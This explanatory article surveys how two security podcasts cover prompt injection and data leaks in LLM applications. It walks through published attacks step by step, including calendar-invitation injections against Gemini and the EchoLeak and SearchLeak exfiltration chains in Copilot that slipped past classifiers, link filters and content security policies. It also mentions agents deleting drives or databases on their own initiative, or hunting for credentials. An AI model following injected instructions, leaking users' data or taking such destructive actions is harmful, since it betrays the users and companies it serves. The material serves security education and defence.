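# Ashish Rajan's podcast discussions of prompt injection and securing LLM applications

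## The two podcasts and the security risks they discuss

Ashish Rajan is a security executive who hosts the *Cloud Security Podcast* and co-hosts the *AI Security Podcast* with Caleb Sima. Both shows are for people who protect companies' computer systems, and since 2024 both have spent much of their time on LLM applications. These are programs that send text to a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and use its output. If an attacker can insert words into that text, the model may follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. This is called prompt injection, and the two shows discuss it more than any other weakness of these applications, usually along with leaks of private data and careless use of the model's output.

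### The hosts and their shows

On his YouTube channel, Rajan describes himself as a chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for an organisation's security, with more than fifteen years in the field. He now advises large companies on adopting generative AI. His book *AI Security Engineering* (Wiley, 2026) is about making AI systems secure rather than using AI as a security tool. At least half of the podcasts' AI episodes are about using AI for security, such as automating the work of security analysts, and have little to do with prompt injection.

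Sima comes from application security, the work of finding flaws in software. According to his biography in SC Magazine's *AI & Hype & Security (Oh My!) & Hacking AI Bias*, he founded SPI Dynamics (later bought by HP), held a senior post at the bank Capital One, built the security team at the data company Databricks and then became chief security officer of the brokerage Robinhood. By December 2026 he was chief security officer at Hadrian.

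TechRiot.io publishes both shows. The *Cloud Security Podcast* is the older and larger, with 364 episodes by late October 2026. An earlier description on the show's page mentions only the public cloud, the computing power that Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out. The current one adds "and for AI systems". The *AI Security Podcast* started in October 2023 as the *AI Cybersecurity Podcast*. The old name still appears in its show notes from autumn 2024 and in the podcast directory Pod Engine.

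Episodes differ in whose views they present, which matters when they are used as evidence. On the *Cloud Security Podcast* Rajan mainly interviews guests, so the claims in the show notes are normally the guest's. On the *AI Security Podcast* Rajan and Sima recorded some episodes without a guest, including their yearly predictions, their conference reports and the comparison of security frameworks described below. These are the best guide to what the hosts think. In other episodes they interview a guest together, as they did in June 2026 with Graham Neray, chief executive of the authorisation company Oso. Rajan sometimes interviews alone, as he did in April 2026 with Elie Bursztein, a Google researcher, and in December 2026 with Sima, his usual co-host. The two shows also share material. In July 2025 the *AI Security Podcast* reran a *Cloud Security Podcast* conversation with Jackie Bow of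 Anthropic and Kane Narraway of Canva.

Some guests have something to sell. Oso sponsored the episode with Neray. Beyond Identity, which sells identity software, sponsored the April 2026 episode of the *Cloud Security Podcast* in which its chief executive, Jasson Casey, discussed prompt injection. The notes to that episode present identity tied to a particular device as "the only way to safely enable AI speed". That claim deserves some skepticism because it favors the sponsor's own product category, though Casey may be right that identity matters a great deal.

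The show notes are promotional summaries and contain errors. The April 2025 notes had the correct name for MCP, the Model Context Protocol, which is a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data. It appeared as "Multi-Cloud Platform" in the May 2025 notes and "Meta-Controller Protocol" in the July 2025 notes. The notes are good evidence of what an episode was about, but weaker evidence of exactly what anyone said.

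### How an LLM application works, and where it breaks

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant for business travel, and an employee asks it how much they can spend on a hotel room in Munich. The question is only a small part of what the model receives. The application starts with the developer's instructions, called the system prompt, which tell the model to answer from the travel policy, keep it short, and never disclose another employee's bookings. Next, the application looks for relevant documents. The developers have already split the company's documents into passages and used a second model to turn each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The application converts the question in the same way and adds the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Fetching relevant documents and adding them to the prompt is called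 retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Finally, the application adds the employee's question and sends everything to the model, which writes a continuation.

The model receives the bundle as a single stretch of text. Markers show where the developer's part ends and the user's begins, and AI companies train their models to give the developer's part more weight, but nothing outside the model enforces that priority. A language model lacks the strict separation that a well-built database program keeps between commands and the data they work on. It processes an instruction in a pasted document as text, just as it does an instruction in the system prompt.

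This gives an attacker two ways to inject instructions. In direct prompt injection, the person using the application types them. For example, an employee might tell the assistant to disregard its rules and list everyone's bookings. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions arrive in content the application retrieves. A hotel might send the company a brochure containing a line of white text on a white background, addressed to any AI model that reads it. The brochure goes into the document store, and when an employee asks about Munich, the search step retrieves it and the application pastes the line into the prompt. The employee has done nothing wrong and will probably never see the line. In his April 2026 conversation with Rajan, Bursztein gave the example of an indirect attack in which a malicious Google Calendar invitation led an AI agent to carry out unauthorised commands. The show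 notes call it "zero-click" because the victim did not have to click on anything.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means prompting a model to break its own content rules, for example by giving weapon-making advice that its maker trained it to refuse. An employee who coaxes the travel assistant into writing something vile has jailbroken the model, but no third party has taken over the application and no bookings have leaked. In RedMonk's *Simon Willison on Industry's Tardy Response to the AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, the software developer Simon Willison discusses how people commonly mistake moderation, which stops a model saying bad things, for security, which stops an attacker extracting private data or triggering the application's tools. A filter that catches every offensive sentence may well let the hotel's white lettering through, because a polite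 request to include some booking details isn't offensive. The podcasts also make this distinction, and a November 2024 episode of the *AI Security Podcast* with the security researchers Daniel Miessler and Joseph Thacker has a chapter of more than nine minutes on jailbreaking versus prompt injection.

The model's output can also be a risk. The travel assistant's reply goes to the employee's web browser, which runs any code it finds in a page. If an attacker gets the model to include code in its reply and the application passes the reply along unchecked, the browser will run it. Another application might put the model's text straight into a database query, with similar results. Security people use the term "insecure output handling" for passing model output to another program without checking it. This can cause damage without an attacker, since a model may produce something dangerous by mistake,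 but the risk is greatest after an injection, when an attacker has partly controlled the output.

To book the room, the assistant needs tools. The developers give the model a list of them, such as a booking system and an email account, and the model uses one by writing a request in a fixed format. The application carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the task is done. A model that can act through tools in this way is an agent. Prompt injection is more dangerous here because a successful attack can send an email or spend money, not just spoil an answer. There are also more openings for an attack, since every tool result, whether a web page or an incoming message, adds text that an outsider may have written.

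### The OWASP list and its rivals

In an episode of 11 July 2024, the hosts compared the main published guides for companies that want to deal with these weaknesses. The episode description lists three: the Databricks AI Security Framework, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose list of web application risks has been a standard reference for years. The chapter list also includes Google's Secure AI Framework, which Bursztein co-wrote.

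Rajan and Sima had some help from the technology under discussion. After introducing the Databricks framework they had the chatbots Claude 3 and ChatGPT each pick out its three main points, then tried the framework on a use case. Later Claude 3 summarised the NIST framework for a five-year-old, and ChatGPT compared it with NIST's older guide to cybersecurity in general. Databricks got about ten minutes, OWASP and NIST about seven each, and Google little more than one. The hosts then spent eight minutes setting the frameworks against one another and closed with a summary. The notes do not name a winner. (Sima had built the security team at Databricks, so he was not a stranger to all four candidates.)

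No single framework could probably have won, because they do different jobs. NIST's is a guide for the whole organisation on who is responsible for AI risk and how to find, measure and respond to it. Databricks' sets out the risks and safeguards for each part of an AI system, from the raw data to the running model. OWASP's is a ranked list of things that go wrong in LLM applications. A board drawing up a policy would get more from NIST's, while a programmer building the travel assistant would get more from OWASP's. OWASP's entries also match the attacks described above most closely.

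The edition in force in July 2024 was version 1.1, from October 2023. OWASP has since replaced it with the 2025 edition, which reordered and renamed several entries:

| Risk | Version 1.1 | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| Sensitive information disclosure (data leaks) | LLM06 | LLM02 |
| Insecure output handling, from 2025 "improper output handling" | LLM02 | LLM05 |
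| Excessive agency (an application with more power to act than it needs) | LLM08 | LLM06 |

The entry numbers are easy to misread because they differ between editions. "LLM02" means unchecked output in the older edition and leaked data in the newer. Some material still in circulation uses the old numbers. ChAI Chat's podcast interview *Ads Dawson*, for example, uses LLM08 for excessive agency and LLM10 for model theft, which is no longer on the list. Rempe (2025), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, matches the newer entries to the Cloud Security Alliance's advice and starts, as OWASP does, with prompt injection. The 2025 edition also has entries with no direct predecessor. One is the leaking of system prompts, which ITSPmagazine's *The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* singles out as an emerging threat. Another, "vector and embedding weaknesses", covers faults in the number-matching step of RAG. The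 2025 edition was still current in mid-2026, when IEEE's *Securing the LLM Stack* (2026) taught engineers the complete list.

That briefing includes a case study in which a single poisoned document involves six of the ten categories. The hotel brochure example also involves several. The white lettering is prompt injection, the bookings it extracts are sensitive information disclosure, and if the reply contains code that the browser runs, that is improper output handling. If the assistant also has an email account it never needed, that is excessive agency. The ranking helps a team decide what to look at first, but a team that checks the entries one at a time could easily miss how one risk leads to another.

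### From chatbots to agents

The *AI Security Podcast* episodes of 2024 mostly concerned models that answer questions: how to protect customer data in a RAG system, how to draw up a threat model for an LLM, and whether to put a filter in front of one. Agents became a major topic in January 2025, when the hosts' plan for the year gave priority to controlling what agents may access. In April 2025 they devoted an episode to MCP and Google's rival Agent-to-Agent protocol. That September, the notes to an episode with Miessler and Jason Haddix, who tests systems by attacking them, described a move "beyond simple prompt injection" to attacks on everything connected to the model. In December 2025 the hosts marked their own prediction that agentic AI was overhyped as correct, but still ranked prompt injection as the number one risk. In 2026 agents took over most of the schedule. Guests discussed how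 to limit agents' permissions, how to contain the damage when one goes wrong and, in Sounil Yu's case, whether prompt injection was the main danger. That autumn, the *AI Security Podcast* ran episodes on Visa's use of agents and on building an MCP server, and the *Cloud Security Podcast* interviewed David Gibson of Varonis about agents that take in untrusted text. In the *AI Security Podcast* of 4 December 2026, Rajan and Sima discussed an attack in which a swarm of agents breached a company's perimeter in under two hours.

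## Prompt injection and whether it can be solved

### The calendar invitation

Elie Bursztein's April 2026 example of a malicious calendar invitation is a type of attack that researchers have described in detail. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Gemini, Google's AI assistant, through invitations, emails and shared documents, using only their own accounts. In the version they tested, a main model planned how to answer each request, and agents carried out the plan with their own tools. One agent worked with Google Calendar, for example, and another with Google Home, which controls household appliances.

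The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions for Gemini in its title. This takes an ordinary laptop and the victim's email address. Nothing happens until the victim asks Gemini something routine, such as what meetings they have this week. The calendar agent then fetches the week's events, and the attacker's title enters the main model's input alongside the victim's question. If the model treats the title as a request, it uses its other tools to carry it out. In demonstrations, the researchers had Gemini turn on a boiler, open windows, delete calendar events, reveal the user's location through the web browser and stream video of the user over Zoom.

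The attacker got Gemini to open the windows, which Gemini had permission to do and the attacker did not. Security engineers call a program tricked in this way a confused deputy. The attacker never broke into Google's servers or the victim's phone.

Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 attacks and rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. They reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google added confirmation prompts for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. The researchers estimated that such measures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. Google's statement described the techniques as "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on the live product.

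Bursztein may have had a different case in mind, however. The show notes describe his example as "recent" and "zero-click" without naming the research, and *Podcasts*, a list on his website, mentions only indirect prompt injection in general. The Gemini paper was eight months old by April 2026, and its calendar attack required the victim to ask a question. On the paper's scale, that counts as standard user interaction, one step short of zero-click.

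The more recent *Weaponizing Calendar Invites*, from the application security firm Miggo, describes hiding dormant instructions in a standard invitation to get past Google Calendar's privacy controls. The researchers obtained private meeting data and created deceptive events "without any direct user interaction". According to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026), the attack exploited Gemini's ability to read everything in a calendar event, including the title, time, attendees and description. That report dates from January 2026, three months before Bursztein's episode, which makes Miggo's case the likelier match, though the link is unconfirmed. The case is also discouraging because it came to light months after Google announced its defences against the earlier calendar attacks.

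Outsiders can also leave text for a model in places other than a calendar. In August 2025, Damian Hasse, the security chief of Moveworks, discussed injection through open-source packages, the free code libraries that programmers download. A coding assistant may read a package's documentation and comments, where the publisher can write anything. In May 2025, Leonard Tang of Haize Labs, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, gave an example of instructions hidden in background noise, where a voice system would pick them up. Daniel Miessler and Joseph Thacker had already discussed injection through images, audio and video in November 2024.

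Some injections can also affect later sessions. One class of attack in the Gemini paper plants instructions in the assistant's long-term memory. Jasson Casey's April 2026 episode of the *Cloud Security Podcast* has a chapter on the same danger in agents generally.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Programmers have dealt with a similar flaw before, called SQL injection. SQL is the language most programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose a company's booking system lets staff search by surname, and a careless programmer builds the search command by pasting whatever the user types into a line of SQL. Someone could type a surname that includes the punctuation SQL uses to end a piece of data, then add a command of their own, and the database would run it.

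The remedy is a parameterised query. The program first sends the database the command with a blank where the surname will go, and the database parses the command. The program supplies the surname only after that. If the surname contains a hostile command, the database searches for a traveller with that text as a surname and finds none. The attacker's skill makes no difference, because the database never interprets the surname as a command.

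Caleb Sima compared prompt injection to SQL injection in 2024, as a guest on another show. In AI Native Dev Podcast's *Does AI Generate Secure Code?*, he told the host, Guy Podjarny, that prompt injection was a problem of the control plane, which carries commands, and the data plane, which carries the material the commands work on. An LLM has one channel for both, with "no distinction between the instructions I'm telling you and the data". Attackers had long hidden SQL commands in stored records and file metadata, so Sima expected them to hide prompts there too. He also pointed out that he and Podjarny could attempt an injection just by talking, since somebody would transcribe the episode and feed the text to a model. The one difference he saw between the two attacks was that prompt injection had so far had "no real mitigation factor".

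Podjarny attributed the problem to LLMs receiving both commands and data as ordinary language. In SQL, the two have different forms, so a program can mark the dangerous punctuation as harmless. With an LLM, "Send the itinerary to this address" may be an order or just a line in an email that the user wants summarised, and the wording doesn't show which. Markers around untrusted text help only as far as the model follows them. Sima recommended keeping commands and data separate as basic hygiene, but said this was very difficult.

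Complete separation would also make many applications less useful. An assistant that could never act on what an email asks would be safe from malicious requests in emails, but people want an assistant that can read a colleague's email and do what it asks. Podjarny observed that the problem is worst when the user and the attacker want similar actions, such as a reply containing some information.

Sima also compared prompt injection to social engineering (the security term for conning people), applied to an AI. SQL injection, his first comparison, has a dependable technical fix, but companies have never found a way to make their staff impossible to fool, so they limit what any one employee can do. Social engineering seems the closer comparison for language models. In 2024, Sima already thought the problem was big enough to hold back what people could do with LLMs, because an AI executive assistant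 is most valuable when it can make decisions and act on them. Podjarny agreed that the danger rises when an assistant can act, since a misleading summary does no harm until a person acts on it.

### The dispute on the podcasts

In September 2025 Miessler and Jason Haddix discussed the state of AI security with the hosts of the *AI Security Podcast*. The show notes describe prompt injection as an unsolved problem, and the chapter list calls it a fundamental one. The notes contain little of their argument for this, but explain why they thought the consequences were growing. Attackers had begun sending malicious content through the model to a company's developers and connected applications. The guests also discussed how hard such attacks are to investigate. Privacy rules in some regions stop companies from logging prompts, so a company may be unable to find out what happened after an injection.

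Rajan and Sima took much the same view. They ranked prompt injection first in their review of 2025, then made it the seventh of their eight predictions in January 2026, calling it the top unsolved threat. They spent more than nine minutes on it, longer than on any other prediction, before turning to the confused deputy problem. These rankings reflect what two experienced security executives worry about most, but they aren't evidence of whether a solution is possible.

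According to the notes to his May 2026 episode, Sounil Yu, co-founder of the security company Knostic, thinks prompt injection is a "red herring" compared with emergent behaviour, meaning harmful things an agent does without any attacker. The example in the notes is an agent that decides to delete a hard drive to finish a poorly defined task. Yu has a good point, because a perfect cure for injection would not prevent this. Other guests had similar fears. Dev Rishi of the data company Rubrik discussed how to reverse an agent's mistakes, such as deleting a production database, and Graham Neray's episode dealt with agents that relentlessly search for passwords and keys to live systems.

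But "red herring" goes too far. In the same episode, Yu criticised OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, because it takes in untrustworthy input while having full access to change the system. A major reason to fear such input is that it may contain injected instructions. Unlike an accident, an attacker can also choose the most damaging target and keep trying. Many companies might accept an agent that goes wrong by itself in one task out of ten thousand. But if a stranger can take control of it in one attempt out of ten thousand, the company has to consider how many attempts the stranger can make, and sending another email takes almost no effort.

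The title of Casey's April 2026 episode, "Solving Prompt Injection & Shadow AI for AI Malware", promises much more than the other guests did. (Shadow AI is AI that employees use without their company's approval.) The chapter on fixing prompt injection names the answer as "attributable identity", which means being able to trace each action to a known person and device. Attribution can help a company investigate an attack, and tying access to a device makes stolen keys less useful, but neither stops a model from following a hidden instruction. Casey himself compared an unchecked agent to Ron Burgundy, the newsreader in the film *Anchorman* who reads out whatever is on the teleprompter, and confirming Burgundy's identity would not stop him from reading the script. In the calendar attack, the real user asked the question on their own phone, so an identity check would have found nothing wrong.

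### What the tests found

The strongest evidence that prompt injection is hard to solve comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers fully or substantially broke all 12, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which would benefit from a working defence.

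The two sets of results differed because of how the original developers had tested. Many had used a fixed collection of known attacks, or automated attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence. A real attacker studies the defence and designs an attack to beat it. Nasr and colleagues did this with automated methods. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks had succeeded in none.

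An attack on a commercial assistant won't necessarily work nine times out of ten. The team tested each defence separately, while companies usually combine several, and they deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten at all, and didn't consider the resources an attacker would need, which also matter to businesses.

The best sources on how often attacks succeed against current models are the system cards that AI companies publish with new models, which describe the tests they ran. The technology news site VentureBeat drew on the February 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) drew on the June card for Claude Fable 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers figures that OpenAI added to its card in August. Wizwand's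 *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists results for five models on a single benchmark in May.

| Model | Test | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt, no safeguards | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
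| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (lowest of five models) | LivePI, indirect injection | 10.7% | Wizwand |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (highest of five models) | LivePI, indirect injection | 29.6% | Wizwand |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injection through chat | about 0.05% | TechRepublic |
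| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection through tools and outside content | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

How often prompt injection succeeds depends heavily on the setting. The same Claude model that resisted every attack in a narrow coding task failed more than half the time on a graphical interface when the attacker had 200 attempts, even with safeguards on. OpenAI's model failed about 75 times as often when the instructions came through outside content as when an attacker typed them into the chat. This is a serious problem for agents because much of their work involves reading outside content. A company that quotes a single figure for its model's resistance to injection has probably left out settings its customers need to know about.

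Repeated attempts also raised the success rate on the graphical interface, from 17.8% after one try to 78.6% after 200. If each try had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 25. Some test cases must therefore have been much harder to break than others, and a determined attacker will look for the easy ones.

Models are improving, at least on some tests. The attack success rate on the coding test fell from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.41% for the later Fable 5. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, which is closely related to Fable 5, had the best result yet on an external prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. On Anthropic's own coding and computer-use safety tests, however, Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview.

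All these rates depend on the attacks the testers thought of. OpenAI used its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, for the direct attacks, and people may find methods it missed, as the contestants did in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The same caution applies to prompt injection.

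Whether prompt injection is "solved" therefore depends on what the word means. SQL injection is solved in the sense that a parameterised query is guaranteed to work against every possible input, and an engineer can explain why. No 2026 test result offers a comparable guarantee for a language model that has to act on ordinary text, so Haddix and Miessler are still correct, in that sense, to call prompt injection unsolved.

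"Solved" could also mean that attacks rarely work, as when people say that email providers have solved spam. By that standard the best models have improved a lot, and they may already be good enough in some narrow settings. If an attacker sent a malicious invitation to a thousand people who all use the same assistant, about 38 of the attacks would succeed at GPT-5.6 Sol's average rate for indirect attacks, and about four would at Fable 5's rate for coding. A company could reasonably accept either number if the assistant can only summarise a calendar, but even four is too many if it can also move money.

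## Data leaks through retrieval and unchecked model output

An assistant that can only read documents and answer questions can still reveal what it has read. Sometimes this happens without an attacker, because the application fetches a document that the user isn't allowed to open. In other cases, an outsider plants a document with hidden instructions that make the model collect private data and send it out. Companies have more reliable remedies for both kinds of leak than for prompt injection itself.

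### Documents the user may not open

Before the travel assistant can search the company's documents, a program must copy them into an index. That program often has administrator access because it needs to read everything. If the index doesn't record who may read each passage, the search picks the passages closest in meaning to the question, regardless of who is asking. An employee who asks what the Munich office costs to run may get a summary of its salaries, taken from a spreadsheet that only the personnel department may open. Nobody may notice the leak, because the question was reasonable and the answer was accurate.

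Thacker's February 2025 guide to hacking AI applications lists a worse version, in which a company indexes internal documents for a chatbot that outsiders can use. In *When Guardrails Aren’t Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler (2025) gave the example of administrator and default passwords exposed through RAG. Software vendors also have to keep their customers' data apart. Edward Wu, founder of Dropzone AI, whose software investigates security alerts for other companies, discussed customer data and RAG on the *AI Security Podcast* in March 2024. A vendor that keeps every customer's files in one index could answer one customer's question from another's files, unless it limits each search to the right customer before ranking passages.

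According to the notes to his August 2025 episode, Damian Hasse regards access control as a deterministic problem, meaning that the same request should always get the same answer. Whether an employee may open the salary spreadsheet is recorded in the company's systems, and ordinary code can look it up. If a developer instead puts the spreadsheet in the prompt and tells the model to keep it from anyone outside personnel, the model has to judge whether a user who claims to be the new head of personnel is telling the truth. It would usually judge correctly, but a permission check needs to be more reliable than that. If the code leaves the spreadsheet out of the prompt, the model can't reveal it, however the request is worded. Microsoft (2025) makes the same distinction between deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails, and probabilistic ones, which only make success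 less likely. Stopping all but a few per cent of indirect injections is good for a language model, but a file server that granted a few per cent of unauthorised requests would be unacceptable.

Guidance from the RSA Conference describes how to build such a check. The application cannot access the documents by itself. When an employee asks a question, the application gets a temporary digital token that gives it the employee's access rights until the question is answered. The application presents the token when it searches, and separate software, called a policy enforcement point, controls access to the data. The employee therefore sees only what they were already entitled to see, and the model has no part in the decision.

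This makes the assistant only as safe as the company's existing permissions, which may not be very safe. In *Securing AI* (2025), a Cloud Security Podcast episode recorded at the BSidesSF conference and released in May 2025, Rajan and Kane Narraway of Canva discussed how to draw up threat models for AI systems. Narraway also gave a talk there on Glean, a tool that searches all of a company's connected systems at once. His *One Search To Rule Them All* (2025) describes authorisation faults that came to light when Canva introduced Glean. In one, restoring content in Atlassian's workplace software wiped the permissions on it. Gupta (2026), in *How does Glean keep sensitive data secure while still using AI?*, writes on Glean's community site that its users see only what they could already open in the original application. Even if that works perfectly, it can't protect content whose permissions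 the original application has lost.

In Pondering AI's *Agentic Insecurities with Keren Katz*, Katz argues that role-based access control, which grants access according to a person's job, "was never successful" because staff share files with the whole organisation without thinking about the settings. An overshared salary file used to be hard to find unless someone knew where to look. An AI assistant will find it for anyone who asks about pay, so a company that starts using one may suddenly discover years of careless sharing.

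An assistant that checks only the asker's permissions can also leak data to other people who read the answer. If a manager asks it a question in a shared chat channel, the reply may include figures that the manager is allowed to see but others in the channel are not. The Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* recommends identifying who will read the reply before the search starts, and using only data that all of them are allowed to see.

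### How a reply can leak data

Permission checks are less help against a planted document. A travel manager is allowed to open everyone's bookings and a brochure sent by a hotel, so the code correctly allows access to both. An attacker can hide instructions in the brochure for the model to gather the bookings. The reply appears on the manager's screen, so the attacker still needs a way to get the data out, which a web browser can provide.

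The notes to Thacker's April episode, AI Security Podcast's *How to Hack AI Applications* (2025), list three flaws that most companies miss: image links that leak data, cross-site scripting from model responses, and cross-site request forgery in chatbots. The last two are much older than language models. Thacker's guide covers all three.

The image leak relies on markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures that many chatbots use to format their replies. The attacker plants text instructing the model to end its answer with a picture from the attacker's server and to put the private data in the picture's web address. When the browser displays the answer, it automatically requests the picture, which sends the full address to the server. The attacker can read the data from the server's record of the request, even if the picture doesn't exist. According to Thacker, the leaked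 data can include the chat history or, if the application reads email, login tokens from the user's messages. The usual fix is to refuse to display pictures from outside servers. A site can also send the browser a Content Security Policy (CSP), a list of the places from which the page may load images and other material, and the browser will block anything from elsewhere.

Cross-site scripting happens when a browser runs code that an attacker got the model to put in its reply. The browser treats the code as the site's own, so in another user's session the code can read that user's conversations or act in their name. An attacker who can only do this in their own browser gains little, so they need a way into someone else's session, such as a planted document. The fix is to encode the reply so that the browser displays code as text, and to remove anything dangerous when converting markdown into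 a web page. Thacker thinks security researchers have paid too little attention to this conversion.

Cross-site request forgery could begin when an employee who is logged in to the travel assistant opens a page on a website that the attacker controls. That page makes the employee's browser send the assistant a request to start a conversation, with the attacker's words as the question. The browser attaches the cookie that identifies the employee, so the assistant treats the request as genuine. The attacker can't read the reply, but the conversation might cancel a booking or leak data through an image link. Thacker's guide gives no fix for this flaw, but web developers have had one for years. The site puts a secret random value in its own pages and rejects any request that lacks it. Other websites can't read the value, so they can't forge the request. Developers can also set cookies so that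 browsers leave them out of most requests from other sites.

### The brochure, step by step

Suppose the travel manager asks which hotels the company uses in Munich and who is staying there next week. The hidden text in the brochure tells the model to put the guests' names and dates into the address of a picture. The company has several chances to stop the leak:

| What happens | Possible check | Would it stop this leak? |
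|---|---|---|
| Someone saves the brochure in the document store | Keep outsiders' files out of the store | Yes, but the assistant can't answer questions about brochures |
| The search finds the brochure and the bookings | Check the manager's permissions | No, because the manager may open both |
| The application prepares to put both in one prompt | Forbid mixing outside files with internal records | Yes |
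| The application sends the prompt to the model | Scan it for hidden instructions with a classifier | Perhaps |
| The model writes the image link | Remove outside images and links before display | Yes, if the filter recognises every way of writing one |
| The browser requests the picture | Allow images only from the company's own servers | Yes, unless one of those servers passes requests on |
| The attacker reads the server's log | None | Too late |

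The permission check fails here only because the manager has such wide access. If the question had come from an employee who could see only their own trips, the model could have leaked only those trips. Companies should check permissions even where they can't prevent injection, because the check limits how much an attacker can take.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, found a leak of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails, files and chats. The group named it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how a single email got past each of Microsoft's safeguards.

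The email first had to get past a classifier that looked for injected instructions. The researchers addressed the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the email read like ordinary office business. They also made it long and repeated the instructions in sections on common subjects, such as holiday leave and onboarding, so that Copilot could retrieve some part of it for many different questions.

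The instructions in the email told Copilot to find the most sensitive information in its context and put it into a web address. Copilot removed outside links from its replies, but only if they were in the usual markdown form. Markdown also lets a writer put a label in the text and give the address further down, and the filter missed links and images written that way. Microsoft's content security policy still stopped the browser from contacting an unknown server. But its long list of permitted sites included Microsoft Teams, which had a service that would fetch any web address given to it. The browser sent its request to Teams, which passed the data to the attacker. The instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email in its answer.

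An attacker could have taken anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files it had fetched. Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click", although the victim had to ask Copilot a question. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and found no sign that anyone had used it against customers.

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on an LLM application that criminals could have used. Aim sells guardrails against such attacks. Willison (2025) saw less novelty in it, describing it as an extended variant of a leak already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) records an earlier leak of this kind in the same Microsoft product. A researcher discovered it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. That attack also began with an email but required the victim to click on a link, whereas EchoLeak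 needed no click and bypassed several defences at once.

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) analysed which defences would have stopped which steps of the attack, without reproducing it. In their table, the measures that stop the final leak include a strict content security policy, a list of approved web addresses and human review of outside content. The table shows that keeping outside emails away from internal questions would not stop the final leak, but their text says that EchoLeak "fails by design" with this measure. The text is more convincing, because an email that never enters the prompt can't instruct the model. However, the measure would also make Copilot ignore some useful emails.

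### Known fixes and what they miss

These flaws have known fixes because they are in the software around the model. A browser can decide whether to load an image by checking its address against a list, while a defence against injection has to work out what someone meant. Google calls indirect injection "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Responsibility for these flaws is also clearer. Thacker assigns output filtering mainly to the application's developer, but resistance to injection jointly to the developer and the model's maker.

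Still, a deterministic check enforces only the rule someone wrote. Copilot's link filter could remove every link in the format it recognised and still let through every link in the other format. In January 2026, Willison (2026) described another leak caused by the same kind of mistake, this time in Superhuman AI, an email assistant. Its CSP allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. Google Forms stored whatever the image request contained, so an attacker could collect the contents of dozens of private emails in their own form.

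In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed another leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a link to Microsoft's own site that contained a ready-made question. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot ran the question with the employee's access. This resembles cross-site request forgery, and a simple remedy would be to fill in the search box and wait for the employee to press Enter. Copilot neutralised images only after it had finished writing its reply. The browser displayed the reply as it arrived, so by then it had already sent the image request. The request went to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which the CSP allowed and which fetched the attacker's address. Bing was already on the list of permitted sites that Ravia had published a year earlier. Microsoft has since fixed this flaw too, but when it closed the Teams route, it evidently did not remove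 every other permitted site that could be used in the same way.

Blocking images still leaves ordinary links, which leak the same data if the user clicks. Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* reports that Google's Gemini blocked outside images but still showed links to new addresses that Google didn't yet know to be malicious. Google closed the researchers' bug report in October 2025 as infeasible to fix and told them the risk was too minor to track as a security bug. Removing every outside link would make an assistant less useful, since people often ask it to find web pages. But an employee can't easily tell when a link to a hotel's website has a colleague's booking hidden in its address.

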